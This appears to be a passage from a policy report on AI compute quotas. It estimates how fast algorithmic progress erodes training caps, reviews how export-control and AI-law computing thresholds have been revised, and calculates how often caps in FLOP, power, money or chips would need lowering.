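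The last row is the most useful for a ceiling near 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP are too small to show the full benefit of existing methods, and the third row includes the gain from the Transformer, which developers under a new cap would already have. The last row combines a 3.7× gain from the Chinchilla rule with a 2.6× gain from innovations that help equally at every size.

Catch-up rates such as Scher's 20× are less exposed to this problem, because they come from successively smaller runs.

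### Progress measured at a fixed size

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, provides a more direct record. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. The data stay the same, and the main track limits models to about 124 million active parameters. Gundlach estimates that the records have cut the computation about 30-fold from a baseline resembling GPT-2, or 1.6× a year over the seven years since GPT-2 appeared. Including better data would raise the total to roughly 300-fold, or 2.2× a year, but that estimate relies on one benchmark and on guesses about how OpenAI trained GPT-2. Some of the contest's tricks probably would not work in larger models.

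In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them, with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer recipes alone reduced the computation needed by 1.24× a year, newer data alone by 1.51×, and both together by 1.57×. The experiment left out synthetic data, and the researchers think careful filtering may help large models less than small ones.

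In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes instead adds up the known innovations. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer itself, have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. Byrnes calls this a quick estimate by a non-expert, but it is close to Patel and Han's figure for recipes.

These results cover only pre-training, so they are too low for developers who can still improve reasoning training and other later stages. Nobody has measured how much the gains from those stages depend on scale. Forethought expects them to depend strongly on it, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

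### Computing as an input to research

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. They adapt a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the computing used for experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If E grows steadily, A's growth rate settles at λ ÷ β times that of E, with both measured in logarithms. If E stops growing, A's growth rate falls towards zero.

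Algorithmic progress would slow gradually. In the next table, efficiency is improving at 3× a year when compute for experiments stops growing. β is set to 1, so efficiency then rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed factor.

| Years after experiment computing stops growing | Efficiency gain at a constant 3× a year | Efficiency gain in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.2 |
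| 3 | 27 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 6.5 |

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that training and experiment compute grow in proportion, and conclude that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they forecast that agents will complete one-month tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the forecast delay is seven years.

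In the main model, computing is the only input to research, and this assumption largely determines the conclusion. The researchers tested a different part of the model, the link between effective compute and capability. Across models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. This supports the link but doesn't show that discovery depends on experiments.

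In an alternative version of the model, researchers' labour makes up about two-thirds of the research input and compute one-third. Halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent. With the paper's values for OpenAI, including staff growth of 1.6× a year, algorithmic efficiency would still improve by about 1.35× a year if compute for experiments stayed flat.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how well labour can replace computing. Its measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if firms can easily replace one input with the other and near 0 if they need both in fixed proportions. The estimate was 2.58 when the computing input was total research computing, but about zero when it was the number of experiments near the size of the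 firm's largest models. The data can't settle which version is right, because there are just 27 observations and both estimates rely on the assumption that every firm always spent a third as much computing on research as on training.

The effect of a quota on experiments depends on its unit. A ceiling on each training run lets a firm run as many smaller experiments as its hardware allows. It may help researchers, because full-size tests stop needing more compute each year while the supply of compute keeps growing. A quota on physical chips limits the total compute for experiments, but that total still grows as chips get faster. If speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, the version with labour gives algorithmic progress of about 1.56× a year. Compute for experiments would stay flat only if the quota capped total computing speed, for example in H100-equivalents, and the firm did not move compute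 from other uses into research.

### How much computing past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides evidence that a cap would do little to slow research. It catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one.

About half of the innovations studied would have been possible with no more total computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s. The experiments for the original Transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and require only short tests. Some of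 these still need many chips at once. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading a model's training across chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues starts monitoring single runs at 10²² FLOP, so on this evidence about half of the innovations would have fallen below its lowest limit. However, among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, requirements grew 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and thinks caps at those levels may slow research.

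The catalogue probably understates how much compute research needs, because it leaves out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale. It also counts every innovation equally, although two of them produced most of the gain in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. A small experiment could have revealed the benefit of one, the Transformer, which already clearly beats the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The other, the Chinchilla rule, makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Forethought, and becomes valuable only in larger runs.

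Small tests can also mislead. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) found that methods known to help large models had no effect on a small model or made it slightly worse. Researchers under a tight cap might reject such methods, but a method that helps only above the cap would not weaken the quota.

### Whether scarcity would redirect research

Barnett's evidence comes from years when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Under a cap, laboratories would have good reason to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods suited to the permitted scale. Barnett considers this shift plausible but does not model it.

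*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that US export controls had this effect in China, and gives DeepSeek's use of restricted H800 chips as an example. But we can't tell from DeepSeek's success what the same researchers would have achieved with more compute. The paper also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The study is weak evidence about the effect of a compute quota, because chip companies that lose customers are in a different position from AI developers who lack chips.

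Publication counts could help show whether research effort shifts under a cap. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) sorts Chinese and American papers into six kinds of efficiency research, including training computation and memory use. Such counts measure how much attention a topic gets, but a rise in papers may not bring a similar rise in efficiency.

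The speedrun is a closer analogue, because its entrants could improve their results only through efficiency. It started in 2024, so the 30-fold reduction took about two years, a rate above 5× a year. The pace probably would not last, because some of the reduction came from adopting methods other researchers had already published and some from tuning to the contest. Still, developers who had just reached a cap might make similar quick gains by using ideas they had neglected while they could simply train larger models.

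### What a ban on research would add

*The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. It suggests that inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Relatively few people can advance the frontier now, so a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to foreign inspectors.

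A ban would be much weaker if AI systems could do the research. Cotra's assessment that AI has already doubled Anthropic's pace suggests this problem is close. A cap on training would not stop a firm from using its existing models to do research.

Nobody has measured how much a ban would slow progress, because no government has tried one at this scale. Patel and Han's results suggest that a ban's scope would matter a great deal. In their experiments, a ban that froze training recipes but allowed better data would have lowered the yearly rate only from 1.57× to 1.51×. A wider ban would have to cover filtering text and writing training examples, which are harder to separate from ordinary software work. The experiments in Barnett's catalogue that used little compute would also be hard to detect.

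The average rate of algorithmic progress may not reflect the main benefit of a ban, which is to reduce the chance of another change as large as the Transformer. Such changes have been rare, so a ban could appear to do nothing for years and still prevent one that would make the quota useless. A ban could also be failing without anyone noticing until such a change occurred.

Forethought argues that if most past algorithmic progress needed growing training runs, a cap on run size would slow progress by itself, and the case for also banning research would be weaker. It also argues that a research ban without a cap would work poorly, because larger runs make good methods easier to recognize. This argument is reasonable for pre-training, but much less is known about later stages of training.

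### Three rates for a capped world

Algorithmic progress has never been measured under a binding cap, so any estimate of its rate under one is partly a judgement. These three rates cover the main possibilities.

| Case | Yearly fall in computation needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3× | research slows sharply and nobody finds a major new design |
| Middle | 2× | run size stays fixed but research on methods and data continues |
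| High | 10× | the cap does not slow progress |

The low rate is close to Byrnes's 30 percent a year for changes to the learning algorithm and to Patel and Han's 1.24× for recipes. It also roughly matches the 1.35× from Whitfill and colleagues' model when computing for experiments stays flat while staff numbers grow. Slowing progress to this rate would require a cap on total computing and probably effective restrictions on both data work and later training stages.

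The middle rate of 2× starts from the fixed-size measurements that include gains from better data, which range from 1.57× to 2.2×. Gains from reasoning and other later training would raise the rate, and experiments lost to the cap would lower it. Most of the fixed-size measurements come from runs around 100,000 times smaller than a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so 2× could easily be too high or too low.

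The high rate is Ho's best guess for all training without a cap. It could continue under a cap if the quota limits single runs but not experiments, or if AI systems do enough research to make up for scarce computing. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data. Developers could still expand their experiments during that year, so this is only a partial test of a cap.

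Where a cap lies far below the largest existing models, Scher's 20× could apply at first, while developers catch up with them.

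## How long computing thresholds in law have lasted

The number in a compute quota has to keep changing as long as algorithms keep improving. Governments have some experience revising computing limits, although they set those limits for other purposes. The longest record comes from US export controls on fast computers, and a shorter one from AI rules issued since 2023.

### Export limits on high-performance computers

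In the 1990s the United States restricted sales of powerful computers to countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles. Officials wrote the limits in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), a measure of peak speed that weighted operations on shorter number formats less, so a 32-bit operation counted as two-thirds of a 64-bit one.

In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. The third tier covered about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer there if it was faster than a set limit, which was at first lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

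| Announced | Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Military limit (MTOPS) | Months since previous change | Growth in civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 45 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 6 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 5 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 | 2.2-fold |

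The civilian limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, or 1.7-fold a year, and changed every 15 months on average. The first limit lasted almost four years, but the next four lasted an average of seven and a half months each. From July 1999 to January 2002 the limit tripled each year, partly because it had fallen far behind the market. Ordinary business computers were approaching the old limits, and officials saw little point in licensing machines that buyers could easily get elsewhere.

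Congress slowed these changes. A 1997 defence act required exporters to notify the government before selling computers above 2,000 MTOPS to third-tier countries, so that agencies could object. The president could raise this notification level, but the new level took effect only 180 days after a report to Congress. When limits were tripling each year, the appropriate level could grow 1.7-fold during that wait. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

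Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), concluded in December 2000 that the controls were ineffective. The limit applied to each computer separately, so a buyer could link many permitted machines into a cluster much faster than the limit allowed. In 2002 GAO also criticized the case for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, because the administration had looked mainly at which computers were becoming widely available and had not properly assessed their military uses.

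The limit of 190,000 MTOPS stayed in place until April 2006, when the government replaced the unit itself. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = Σ (weight × peak 64-bit speed)

The sum covers all the processors in a machine, with a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The first APP limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. By late 2018 the limit had risen to 29 trillion, growing about 1.3-fold a year.

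AI training mostly uses 16-bit or shorter numbers, so APP is a poor guide to a chip's value for AI. The later controls on AI chips use TPP instead. People drafting a quota should expect to replace the unit occasionally as well as revise the number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, recommends that AI laws provide for both.

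### The EU's 10²⁵ and the American 10²⁶

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can rebut this presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that period by another three. The threshold was still 10²⁵ two years after the Act entered into force, when the Center for Data Innovation published Michelle Lopes Maldonado's comparison of frontier AI laws, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

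In the United States, almost every proposal has set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces this high threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ then. The order let the Commerce Department update its technical conditions, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The first model known to have exceeded the threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out the following month, so the threshold never applied to a released model while the order was in force.

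California, New York and Illinois then adopted the same number, 10²⁶, in their frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, Senate Bill 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions, but the review leads only to recommendations, and only the legislature can change the number. An earlier version would have let the state's attorney general adjust a definition by regulation. Legislators removed that power as one of several changes made to answer opponents, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

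The threshold has stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, while the capability that can be reached with that much computation has risen. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would have taken 10²³. At either rate, a developer could match the models that the order's drafters had in mind without coming under any of the three state laws.

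### Federal bills and who could change the number

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but several bills show how legislators would handle updates to computing thresholds. The table covers three that use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

| Bill | Who could change the threshold | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) | Congress, on the Commerce Department's recommendation | recommendations at least every two years |
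| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | the energy secretary proposes, Congress must approve by joint resolution | no fixed schedule reported |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | a Commerce under secretary, who may only raise it | review at least every two years |

The first row comes from the text of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, and the second from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Both bills leave the final decision to Congress, so frequent changes would be unlikely.

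The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), gives the under secretary more freedom to change the threshold by regulation, but only to raise it. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after final publication. The bill's July text counts computing from the original training run together with later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The under secretary would have to choose a level that covers the models posing catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

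These instructions conflict, because a threshold meant to keep covering dangerous models may have to fall as algorithms improve. The under secretary could find that models trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous and still have no power to include them. The bill's emergency powers would not cover these models either. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the commerce secretary could suspend work on a "frontier model" that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model below 10²⁶ operations does not meet that definition.

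Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three by the powers they would create rather than by number of operations. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Both bills rely on independent organizations to examine models.

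The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, comes closest to a compute quota. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, to make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". An input limit could apply to chips, power, money or training FLOP. The agency could presumably tailor the limits to each company and change them without a new law. Representative Sara Jacobs describes the bill as "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

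Congress could also state a quota's purpose in the statute and leave the number to an agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes how regulatory laws often pair a broad definition in the statute with a more technical one that an agency writes and updates. The agency would need authority to lower the number, which the July FRONTIER Act does not give.

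### A Californian cap with quarterly changes

On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act in California, with Attorney General Rob Bonta among its sponsors. Unlike the state laws above, the bill would cap computing. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it would limit the share of computing power that the largest laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). It targets the five fastest-moving laboratories. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter.

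Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill under which developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would have to verify the reports. They would give a regulator much more information than a megawatt reading does.

A cap on a share of computing does not depend on the speed of any particular chip, but it loosens as a laboratory grows. If a laboratory may use 20 percent of its computing for this research and its total computing grows 2.5-fold in a year, the permitted amount also grows 2.5-fold. To hold that amount constant, the emergency services office would have to cut the share to 8 percent by the end of the year, and cut it further to account for better algorithms. Quarterly cuts of about a fifth could keep up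 with the growth in computing.

### How many models pass a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year as computing becomes cheaper and more developers can afford large training runs. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models will exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028. They estimated the computing that would be available for AI, allocated part of it to training, and divided that part among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

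| Threshold | Models expected by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 to 148 |

Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation. Constant percentage growth between those figures would give about 55 models at the end of 2028 if the dates mean the end of each year, or about 105 if they mean the start. Both values lie within Kumar and Manning's interval.

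Actual counts can test these forecasts only roughly. By June 2025, a little more than two years after GPT-4 became the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI had identified just over 30, or about 13 new models a year. Reaching even the low end of the forecast would take about 21 a year from then on, and the high end nearly 80. Because developers are secretive, the true number is probably higher than any public list shows. But training computation grew slowly in the year to February 2026, so fewer models may have reached 10²⁶ than older trends implied.

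When a law imposes paperwork on models above a compute threshold, growth in the number of such models brings more companies under rules that legislators designed for a few. Maldonado expects a threshold meant for a handful of systems to cover a couple of hundred, and calls the result a compliance tax on harmless models. If a treaty instead banned training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, a high count would not show that the limit was too low. A forecast of 103 to 306 such models would be an estimate of how many runs the ban would prevent, or how many existing models it would have to deal with if it came late.

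### Thresholds relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested thresholds set relative to the largest model at the time of each release. They forecast that these thresholds would cover a roughly stable number of models each year, though the forecasts have wide uncertainty intervals.

| Models covered | Share of the largest model's FLOP | Median number a year |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude | above 32 percent | about 7 |
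| Within 1 order of magnitude | above 10 percent | about 15 |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude | above 3 percent | 21 to 22 |

A relative threshold suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff because it keeps the workload steady. The EU's law already has something similar alongside its fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

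If a threshold is set as a fraction of the largest training run, a developer has to know the size of that run before starting its own, and that figure may be a competitor's secret. One company can also release its rivals from their duties by training a much bigger model. If the largest run grows from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run rises from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer be covered even though it is as capable as before.

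A relative threshold used as a cap either stays fixed or falls every year, depending on which runs it refers to. If a law bans any run above a tenth of the largest ever, no lawful run can set a new record, so the limit never moves and, like any other fixed number, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the law instead compares each run with the largest of the previous year, the limit falls tenfold every year. A drafter could deliberately set the limit at half the previous year's largest run, so that it at least halves each year, enough to offset algorithmic progress of 2× a year. But a published schedule of yearly cuts would do this more simply, without depending on what a developer chose to train.

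### Raising a threshold and lowering a cap

The export limits, the FRONTIER Act threshold and the relative thresholds all rise because each is meant to cover only leading products, whereas a quota meant to hold capability down has to fall. The export record shows that a government can revise a computing limit every few months, but it is weaker evidence that a government could tighten one as quickly.

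Raising a threshold frees companies from licences or reports, and computer makers lobbied for higher limits in the 1990s. Lowering a cap takes away something companies were allowed to do, and could outlaw a training run that a developer has already planned and paid for. The need to raise an export limit is also easy to see once an ordinary business computer has passed it, while the case for lowering a training cap depends on disputed estimates of algorithmic progress.

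The effect of a delay also depends on whether the limit is being raised or lowered. While Congress considered a higher MTOPS level, the stricter one stayed in force, so the delay favoured caution. When a limit is being lowered, the looser one stays in force during the delay, and developers keep improving their algorithms under it. The next table applies waiting times from the measures above to a cap that needs lowering, using the middle and high rates of algorithmic progress from the previous section.

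| Wait | Example | Growth in effective compute at 2× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | US export limits from 2000 | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 3 months | EU objection period | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 180 days | US export limits from 1997, FRONTIER Act | 1.4-fold | 3.1-fold |
| 18 months | start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 2.8-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 years | longest gap between FRONTIER Act reviews | 4-fold | 100-fold |

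At the middle rate, a wait of up to six months does little harm. At the high rate, effective compute would triple during that wait, and a two-year review cycle would make the cap almost meaningless. Actual waits would be longer, because officials also need time to notice the problem, agree on a number and write the rule.

Governments have occasionally tightened a computing limit. When Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the first US export rule on AI chips, the Commerce Department tightened the rule to cover them about a year later. It could do this by regulation, without a vote in Congress, and most of the cost fell on sales to a rival country. A domestic quota would impose its costs on domestic companies, and under a treaty each reduction might also need a rival government's consent. Drafters could write scheduled reductions into the original agreement and require a vote to stop them,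 so that the cap would keep falling if the parties failed to agree.

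## How often each unit would need revision

A quota needs revision once the effective compute it permits has drifted by the tolerance factor. If the drift compounds at a steady erosion rate, the revision interval in years is:

revision interval = ln(tolerance factor) ÷ ln(erosion rate)

For example, if drafters accept a doubling and the erosion rate is a factor of 4 a year, the interval between revisions is ln 2 ÷ ln 4, or half a year.

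### Intervals for a twofold tolerance

The next table applies the formula to all four units, using the central hardware estimates from the earlier sections. An algorithmic rate of 1× means no progress, 1.6× is close to the measurements made at a fixed run size, 3× is the familiar 2024 estimate, and 10× is Ho's best guess for all training without a cap.

| Quota unit | Hardware growth per year | Months at 1× | Months at 1.6× | Months at 3× | Months at 10× |
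|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | none | never | 17.7 | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Power | 1.34 | 28.4 | 10.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| Money | 1.49 | 20.9 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Chips | 1.6 | 17.7 | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.0 |

At 2×, the middle case for a capped world, the intervals between revisions are 12 months for training FLOP, 8.4 months for power, 7.6 months for spending and 7.2 months for chips.

The unit matters most when algorithms improve slowly, because the logarithm turns the product of the two growth factors into a sum:

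ln(erosion rate) = ln(hardware factor) + ln(algorithmic factor)

For a chip quota, the hardware term is 0.47. The algorithmic term is also 0.47 if algorithms improve 1.6× a year, and rises to 1.10 at 3× and 2.30 at 10×. Hardware therefore causes half of the drift at 1.6× but only 17 percent at 10×. Setting the quota in FLOP instead of chips lengthens the interval between revisions by nine months at 1.6× and by less than three weeks at 10×.

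A government that expects to slow AI research would gain a lot from a FLOP quota. If it expects progress to continue at 10× a year, it should choose the unit based on other factors, such as what inspectors can check.

The table assumes that developers have already raised utilization and run length as far as they will go. If algorithms are frozen but runs keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, a chip quota lasts about 10 months instead of 18, and a power quota 13 months instead of 28. Slow replacement of old chips makes both quotas last longer in the first years.

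### A tenfold tolerance and uncertain inputs

With a tenfold tolerance every interval is 3.3 times as long, because ln 10 is 3.3 times ln 2.

| Quota unit | Months at 1× | Months at 1.6× | Months at 3× | Months at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | never | 59 | 25 | 12 |
| Power | 94 | 36 | 20 | 11 |
| Money | 69 | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| Chips | 59 | 29 | 18 | 10 |

How much drift is acceptable depends on what the quota is for. MIRI says someone worried about job losses might want limits so low that nobody ever trains a better model than those that already exist. That would leave almost no room for drift. MIRI's own aim is to prevent superintelligence, and it hopes the dangerous level lies above today's frontier. If it does, there is some room for drift, but nobody knows how much.

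The inputs are also uncertain, so the next table shows how much the revision intervals change across their published ranges. The hardware rows hold algorithms fixed and use 90 percent confidence intervals, and the last row uses Ho's 80 percent range for algorithmic progress.

| Quota unit | Range of yearly growth | Twofold tolerance (months) | Tenfold tolerance (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.25 to 1.43 | 23 to 37 | 77 to 124 |
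| Money | 1.36 to 1.66 | 16 to 27 | 55 to 90 |
| Chips | 1.5 to 1.7 | 16 to 21 | 52 to 68 |
| Training FLOP | 2 to 50 | 2 to 12 | 7 to 40 |

The ranges for money and chips overlap so much that their order in the earlier tables is uncertain. Uncertainty about algorithms changes the FLOP interval almost sixfold, whereas uncertainty about hardware changes the other intervals by a factor of 1.7 at most.

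Frequent revisions limit the error from misjudging how fast effective compute grows. If regulators plan for growth of 10× a year and the true rate is 50×, a twofold tolerance has them revise after 3.6 months, when effective compute has grown 3.2-fold instead of doubling. With a tenfold tolerance, they revise after a year, when it has grown 50-fold instead of tenfold. But only a handful of new models appear in a few months, and researchers can't yet measure the growth rate to within a factor of two. A regulator with a twofold tolerance would therefore often be unable to tell whether the quota had already drifted beyond it.

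### Delay and the starting margin

A quota keeps drifting while officials collect data, negotiate and wait for a new limit to take effect. At 3× a year, a chip quota drifts twofold in 5.3 months, less than the 180 days that some American rules have required before a new limit applies. Regulators would have to start each revision before the previous one was in force.

They can allow for this by starting below the level they consider safe:

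starting quota = highest acceptable level ÷ erosion rate^(review interval + delay)

Both times are in years. The delay runs from the data behind a decision to the day the new quota applies.

Suppose a government wants nobody to exceed an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP, measured by today's methods. It reviews the quota once a year, and each revision takes six months. A limit based on today's data would take effect in six months and stay in force for another year, so it has to allow for 18 months of drift. At today's efficiency, about 3,250 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization.

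| Quota unit | Algorithmic progress per year | Drift over 18 months | Starting quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | 3× | 5.2-fold | 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chips | 3× | 10.5-fold | 309 chips |
| Training FLOP | 10× | 32-fold | 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Chips | 10× | 64-fold | 51 chips |

Even in the mildest case, the margin limits developers at first to a fifth of the computation that the government considers acceptable. Faster procedures shrink the margin, and cutting a month from the decision helps as much as cutting a month from the review interval. With a 60-day delay, the first row would start at 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

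If the government plans for progress of 3× a year and the actual rate is 10×, a ceiling of 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP permits the forbidden level after less than nine months. By the time the next limit applies, the old ceiling permits six times that level.

A later cut can't fully repair such an error. *The Closing Window* points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best openly released models take up about a terabyte, so copying them is easy, and no government can yet prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy. If someone trains a dangerous model before the cut, inspectors have to control which models people run as well as which they train, which is much harder. This is a reason to set quotas with a generous margin rather than rely on correcting them quickly.

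### Fixed dates, schedules and triggers

Regulators could review the quota on fixed dates, agree on a schedule of cuts in advance, or revise it whenever an event shows that it has weakened. Hardware gains are a good test of these options because they arrive unevenly. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers jumps each time a new chip becomes available. Epoch AI reports that chips bought in 2024 gave 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and that the gain in 2025 was 91 percent.

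Epoch's quarterly data show how each method would have worked for a spending cap that began in early 2023. The test assumes that regulators want the cap to keep buying the same total chip performance, and it leaves out algorithms. The range shows how much chip performance the cap would have bought at different times through 2025, with the starting amount set to 1.

| Method | Range if cuts apply at once | Range if each cut takes six months |
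|---|---|---|
| No revision | 0.94 to 2.5 | same |
| Review at the end of each year | 0.94 to 1.8 | 0.94 to 2.2 |
| Scheduled cuts to offset 49 percent a year | 0.62 to 1.0 | same |
| Cut when Nvidia's next leading chip goes on sale | 0.74 to 1.1 | 0.94 to 1.7 |

At the first yearly review, in late 2023, officials would have found that a dollar bought slightly less performance than at the start of the year, and they might well have concluded that the cap needed little attention. Two years later, the cap they had just updated would have allowed 80 percent more performance than intended.

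Under this schedule the cap never loosens, but the cuts come too early. By late 2024 firms could have bought only 62 percent of the intended performance, because the new chips had hardly arrived. A drafter in 2023 also could not have known the 49 percent rate. With the older estimate of 33 percent a year, firms could have bought between 74 and 120 percent of the intended performance, which is better on the whole.

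The trigger stays closest to the target if regulators act immediately. The first cut, in late 2024, divides the cap by 1.9 because the GB200 offers 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar. The second divides it by 1.3 when the GB300 follows. A six-month delay removes much of the benefit, although regulators could calculate each cut from published specifications before the chip ships.

Someone must also decide which chips count when revising the cap. Amazon's Trainium2 appeared in early 2024 with more than four times the H100's performance per dollar, based on what the chip cost Amazon, but it made up 0.3 percent of spending that quarter. A rule that adjusted the cap for any better chip would have cut it to less than a quarter of its previous level because of a product that most firms couldn't buy.

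The release of a new chip doesn't show whether algorithms have improved, so a FLOP ceiling needs a different trigger for revision. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest testing models on a broad set of abilities and lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given level of ability with less computation than any earlier model. The tests needn't detect every danger, since they only measure how much ability a given amount of computation now produces. The researchers leave open which tests to use, and they want a substantial safety margin until testing improves.

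This trigger necessarily comes late, because someone must train the more efficient model before anyone can test it. Developers would also have a reason to hide their progress, since a good result would tighten the limit on their next run.

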